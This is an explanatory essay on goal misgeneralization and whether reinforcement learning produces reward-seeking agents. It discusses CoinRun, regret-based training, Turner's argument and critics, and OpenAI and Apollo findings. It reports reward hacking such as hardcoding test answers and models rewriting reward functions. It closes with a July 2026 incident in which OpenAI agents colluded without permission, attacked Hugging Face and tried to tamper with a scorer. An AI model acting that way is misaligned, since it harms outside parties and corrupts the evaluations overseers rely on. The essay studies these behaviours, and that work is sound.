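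"Move right" is still an observer's description. To make it more precise, Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations for an agent's path, which they write as τ:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

The first formula adds up how likely the path is under each possible goal R. The second adds up how likely it is under each possible fixed rule d for choosing actions, whether or not the rule serves a goal. In both, η is how plausible each goal or rule was beforehand. The paper defines goal misgeneralization as the case where the first sum is larger but the agent earns little reward.

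They tested this in a small grid where any accessible square could be the goal. The probability that an agent was pursuing some goal was above 99.9% for one that reliably went to the goal's old position, and about 7% for one that had memorised a route and got lost when its starting point changed. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds. It also uses only behaviour, so a high probability doesn't mean that the network stores a goal in the way the Sokoban network stores a route. Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments don't show whether the agent has an internal search process.

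### Why reward can't choose between two goals

On the training levels, "reach the coin" and "go right" lead to the same actions and the same rewards. The policy-gradient update is the average of A(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s), and the reward affects only the advantage A. Since A is the same for both goals, the reward doesn't favour the coin. Which goal the agent learns depends on the other factor, ∇ log π(a | s), which gives the direction of change in the network's weights.

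A very small network can illustrate this. Suppose that it moves right with probability:

π(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁c + w₂))

Here c is 0.5 when the coin is to the right and −0.5 when it is to the left. The weight w₁ determines how strongly the network responds to the coin's position, and w₂ is a tendency to go right wherever the coin is. Both weights start at 0. In training, the coin is always to the right, so every update changes w₁ by half as much as w₂.

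Suppose training stops with w₁ at 1.6 and w₂ at 3.2. The sum in the exponent is then 1.6 × 0.5 + 3.2 = 4, and the network goes right 98% of the time. If the coin is to the left, the sum is 1.6 × (−0.5) + 3.2 = 2.4, and the network still goes right 92% of the time.

Now suppose that the coin is more prominent in the input, so that c is 2 or −2. Every update then changes w₁ by twice as much as w₂. With w₁ at 1.6 and w₂ at 0.8, the sum in training is again 4, so the network behaves as before. But with the coin to the left, the sum is −3.2 + 0.8 = −2.4, and the network goes right only 8% of the time. The two networks perform equally well in training and learned from the same reward. An observer would say they have different goals, and the difference arises only because the coin was more prominent in one network's input.

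Real networks are much more complicated, but Langosco and colleagues expect the same kind of influence. A substitute goal is more likely if it relies on simpler features than the intended one, or if the agent makes progress towards it more often. For example, the agent collects keys more often than it opens chests. The researchers see people's evolved desires, such as those for food or love, as substitute goals too.

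Placing some coins at random makes the returns differ, but only slightly. Suppose 2% of levels have a randomly placed coin and an agent running right collects half of those coins by accident. Its average reward is 10 × (0.98 + 0.02 × 0.5) = 9.9, compared with 10 for an agent that always reaches the coin. Training has to be accurate enough for this 1% difference to affect what the agent learns.

### Training on the levels that matter

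In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) worked out when such a small difference is enough. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent could pursue the substitute goal perfectly there and still do badly at the intended one. If returns are scaled between 0 and 1 and a share α of the training levels are distinguishing, an agent that pursues the substitute goal can lose at most α on average.

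Training never finds the exact best policy. If it accepts any policy whose average return is within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, it may accept one that pursues the substitute goal. For example, if 1% of levels are distinguishing and training tolerates a shortfall of 0.02, the reward doesn't rule out the substitute goal. The proof shows only that this can happen and doesn't estimate how often.

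Their proposed remedy is to concentrate training on levels where the agent has the most to gain. They measure this by regret:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

V(π; θ) is the expected return of policy π on level θ, and the maximum is over all possible policies π′. In the cheese maze, an agent that always goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there, and high regret when the cheese is reachable but elsewhere. A second program, called the adversary, therefore picks levels with the cheese elsewhere until the agent learns to go to the cheese. An impossible level has a return of 0 but also a regret of 0, so the adversary doesn't pick it.

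Ideal training of this kind rules out goal misgeneralization. The policy can see which level it is in, so at least one policy does as well as possible on every level, with a regret of 0. If training produces a policy whose regret is at most ε on the worst possible levels, its regret is also at most ε on any other mix of levels, including those it meets after training.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested existing approximations in three mazes, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. In two of the mazes, ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels taught the wrong goal until that share reached about 10%. In the third, 1% was enough. The methods based on regret usually needed fewer distinguishing levels. For instance, when the cheese was usually in the corner, all of them taught the right goal at 1%, and some did so at lower shares.

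Regret is hard to measure in practice because nobody knows the best possible return on a new level. The researchers instead used the highest return the agent had achieved there. In the maze with keys and chests, the agent rarely did well by chance on the distinguishing levels, so the estimated regret was unreliable, and one of the new methods did worse than ordinary training. When a separate algorithm calculated the best possible return, the same method succeeded in all three mazes at every share of distinguishing levels they tested.

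The adversary must also be able to produce distinguishing levels. When the initial levels included none, the most flexible method succeeded only if its random changes to existing levels could create them. The reward has to be correct on these rare levels, where a designer is most likely to have overlooked something. Other researchers have tried describing the task to the agent in words, or having it ask an expert when a situation is unfamiliar.

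### Reinforcement without a desire for reward

The CoinRun agent didn't learn to seek the coin. Whether agents learn to seek reward itself is a separate question. An agent that did might try to take control of its reward signal instead of doing its task. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce such agents. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward, so earning a lot of reward isn't enough to make an agent a reward optimizer.

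In Turner's main example, a person trains an AI system by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the calculations that led the system to do this, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. Turner sees no reason why the system would press the button itself if it later worked out what the button does, since training never strengthened any calculation aimed at pressing it. A system that cared about clearing up rubbish might even avoid the button, because pressing it would change what the system cares about and leave more rubbish on the floor.

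Training selects agents that earn a lot of reward, but Turner argues that this doesn't show what the agents will pursue. The argument is close to the explanation for CoinRun. If an agent earns a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects as for earning reward. It selects for everything that reliably goes along with reward.

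Another objection is based on proofs that Q-learning converges to the best policy if the program keeps trying every action in every state. Turner writes that, by this logic, a person's learning process would eventually lead them to travel across the world for a highly rewarding drug they had never tried. Real agents don't explore that thoroughly, and one that did would soon destroy itself. Similarly, the pricing programs never discovered profitable deviations that they had stopped trying.

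Turner later added that the essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO. He also replaced his claim that reward always strengthens the calculations that came before it with the claim that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. He accepts that some people value reward for its own sake, and expects that capable agents may too, though less than they value other things.

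### Systems that do pursue reward

Some readers accepted only the narrower claim that current methods don't guarantee a policy that acts to maximise its reward. The CoinRun experiments support this claim, but we can infer little from it about what a more capable agent would learn.

Others pointed out that reward and task rarely match perfectly. When they differ, an agent that works out what earns reward will do better than one that just does the task, so training should gradually favour it. Turner's side can reply that the agent may already care about the task by the time it understands how training works. The critics find this plausible only if the reward almost never favours anything other than the task during training, which isn't the case for a language model that can pass coding tests by cheating.

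A third reply is that many programs, such as DQN and AlphaZero, pursue reward by design because they choose actions by their estimated return. The scope Turner later gave his essay excludes these programs, but they are central examples of reinforcement learning.

The CoinRun critic shows a limit to this argument. A program that followed its estimates would have gone to the end wall whether or not a coin was there. Choosing actions by estimated reward therefore differs from pursuing actual reward whenever the estimate is wrong.

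The writer Gwern Branwen argues that Turner's claim fails even for policy-gradient methods, because they can train a network that itself learns from rewards. Suppose only one of two levers gives a reward, and they occasionally swap roles. A simple network with no input learns to pull the left lever. If training stops and the levers then swap, it will keep pulling the left one forever. But a network with a memory, trained on many swaps and given its past rewards as input, will change levers after a few failures, even though its weights are frozen.

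The number of failures the network needs to see before changing levers depends on how common swaps are. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 90% of the time and the bad one 10%, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they have just swapped. Each failure is nine times as likely if they have swapped. After three failures in a row, the odds of a swap are 729 to 999, so it is still better to stay. After four, they are 6,561 to 999, and it is better to change. A well-trained network would act as if it had done this calculation, though the calculation is not part of the training method.

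Branwen's example shows that model-free training can produce a network that adapts to rewards, just as the Sokoban network showed that it can produce one that plans. But the network's only task in Branwen's example is to get reward, so it never has to choose between reward and something else it was trained to do. The example therefore doesn't show whether the network meets Turner's definition.

Turner also points to people, who learn from reward signals in the brain yet care about friends and dogs, and usually don't try to stimulate those signals directly. One critic answered that this is weak evidence, because many things besides reward learning shape what people want.

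### Predictions that could settle the dispute

Turner has since made a testable prediction that ordinary reinforcement learning will not by itself produce a system that meets two conditions. First, when the system must choose between getting reward without doing the task and doing the task without reward, it chooses the reward more than 70% of the time, across a variety of tasks. Second, it tries to influence the reward signal, for example by altering the reward function, without having been told to maximise reward.

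He now considers such a result more likely than he did in 2022. The system in his rubbish example started with no concept of reward, so training had no thoughts about reward to strengthen. But a language model is trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins.

Those who expect capable agents to pursue reward instead predict that agents that plan, or that learn while they work, will follow the reward when it moves away from the original task, and will do so more reliably as they become more capable. If they are right, it becomes more important to protect the reward signal from tampering. Turner would put the effort into finding out which habits and aims a given training process builds.

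In December 2025, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed another way to predict motives. They ask how much having a given motive would cause a model to be selected. Their example is a model that wants as many paperclips as possible to exist in the distant future. If the model is competent, it will behave well enough in training to be deployed, because deployment gives it influence over the number of paperclips. Training would then favour the motive even though nobody rewarded paperclips.

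The method also shows that "wanting reward" can mean several things. For example, a model might want a high number in the file where the developers record its rewards. If it edited that file without changing the reward used in training, training would not reinforce the edit.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is plausible because it is a simple goal and needs no reasoning about how reward serves a further purpose. But the same is true of related goals, such as gaining influence after deployment. If these goals lead to the same behaviour in training, reward provides no basis for selecting one over another, just as it provided none for selecting the coin over the right-hand wall.

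### Reward-seeking in language models

A language model that writes the expected answers into its code to pass a test is exploiting its reward, but this doesn't make it a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. It may have learned that such shortcuts count as solutions. Turner thinks nearly all the cheating seen so far is of this kind. He also cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude, step by step, towards rewriting its own reward function. Claude did so in well under 1% of trials.

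OpenAI uses a broader definition. A model is reward-seeking if it forms an idea of its grader, whether a person or a program, and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. A model can meet this definition without preferring reward to the task.

During training, several leading models have reasoned explicitly about what their grader would reward, without being specially prompted to. OpenAI treats this as evidence of reward-seeking but a poor measure of it, since a model can act on its beliefs about the grader without writing them down. Written reasoning can also make a model appear to seek reward when it doesn't. "To get a higher reward, I should do this" might be a loose way of saying "to do this well", or a phrase the model picked up from texts about AI. It might also mean that the model seeks reward as a means to another goal, or for its own sake.

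Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, found in a joint study with OpenAI that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking during training. The resulting models may act against their developers' intentions when they believe this will bring a higher reward. That is evidence against the idea that training on reward leaves a model indifferent to how it is graded. It doesn't contradict Turner's narrower prediction, because OpenAI's definition of reward-seeking covers both models that value the grader's approval for its own sake and models that use it to protect another aim, such as avoiding modification.

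### Motives in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test worked together without permission and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that they seemed mainly interested in how the test's automatic scorer worked, not in stealing the answers. Many were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

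Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation, reports in a summary with the same title that the agents most often said they joined to learn about the scorer so they could trick or tamper with it. Some gave other reasons, such as looking for solutions to particular tasks. The agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people. METR also found that they were generally inclined to help other agents.

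This fits OpenAI's definition of reward-seeking well, since the agents' behaviour depended on what they believed about the scorer. It also weakens the claim that language models never think about how they are graded. But an agent might study the scorer because it wants a high score for its own sake, because it thinks its task is to get a passing score, or because it expects a good score to help it achieve something else. The wish to help other agents doesn't fit neatly with any of these motives, although the agents also believed that the shared research would be useful.

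The evidence is also limited because the investigators had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. The investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the findings can't show whether reward had strengthened an interest in scorers, a habit of persisting at impossible tasks or something else.

To separate the possible motives, researchers would have to put the agents in situations where each motive leads to a different action, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin. For example, they could let an agent choose between finishing a task that nobody will score and getting a high score for a task it hasn't done. The investigators could not run such a test on the main model in the incident because they had its transcripts but could not give it new tasks.
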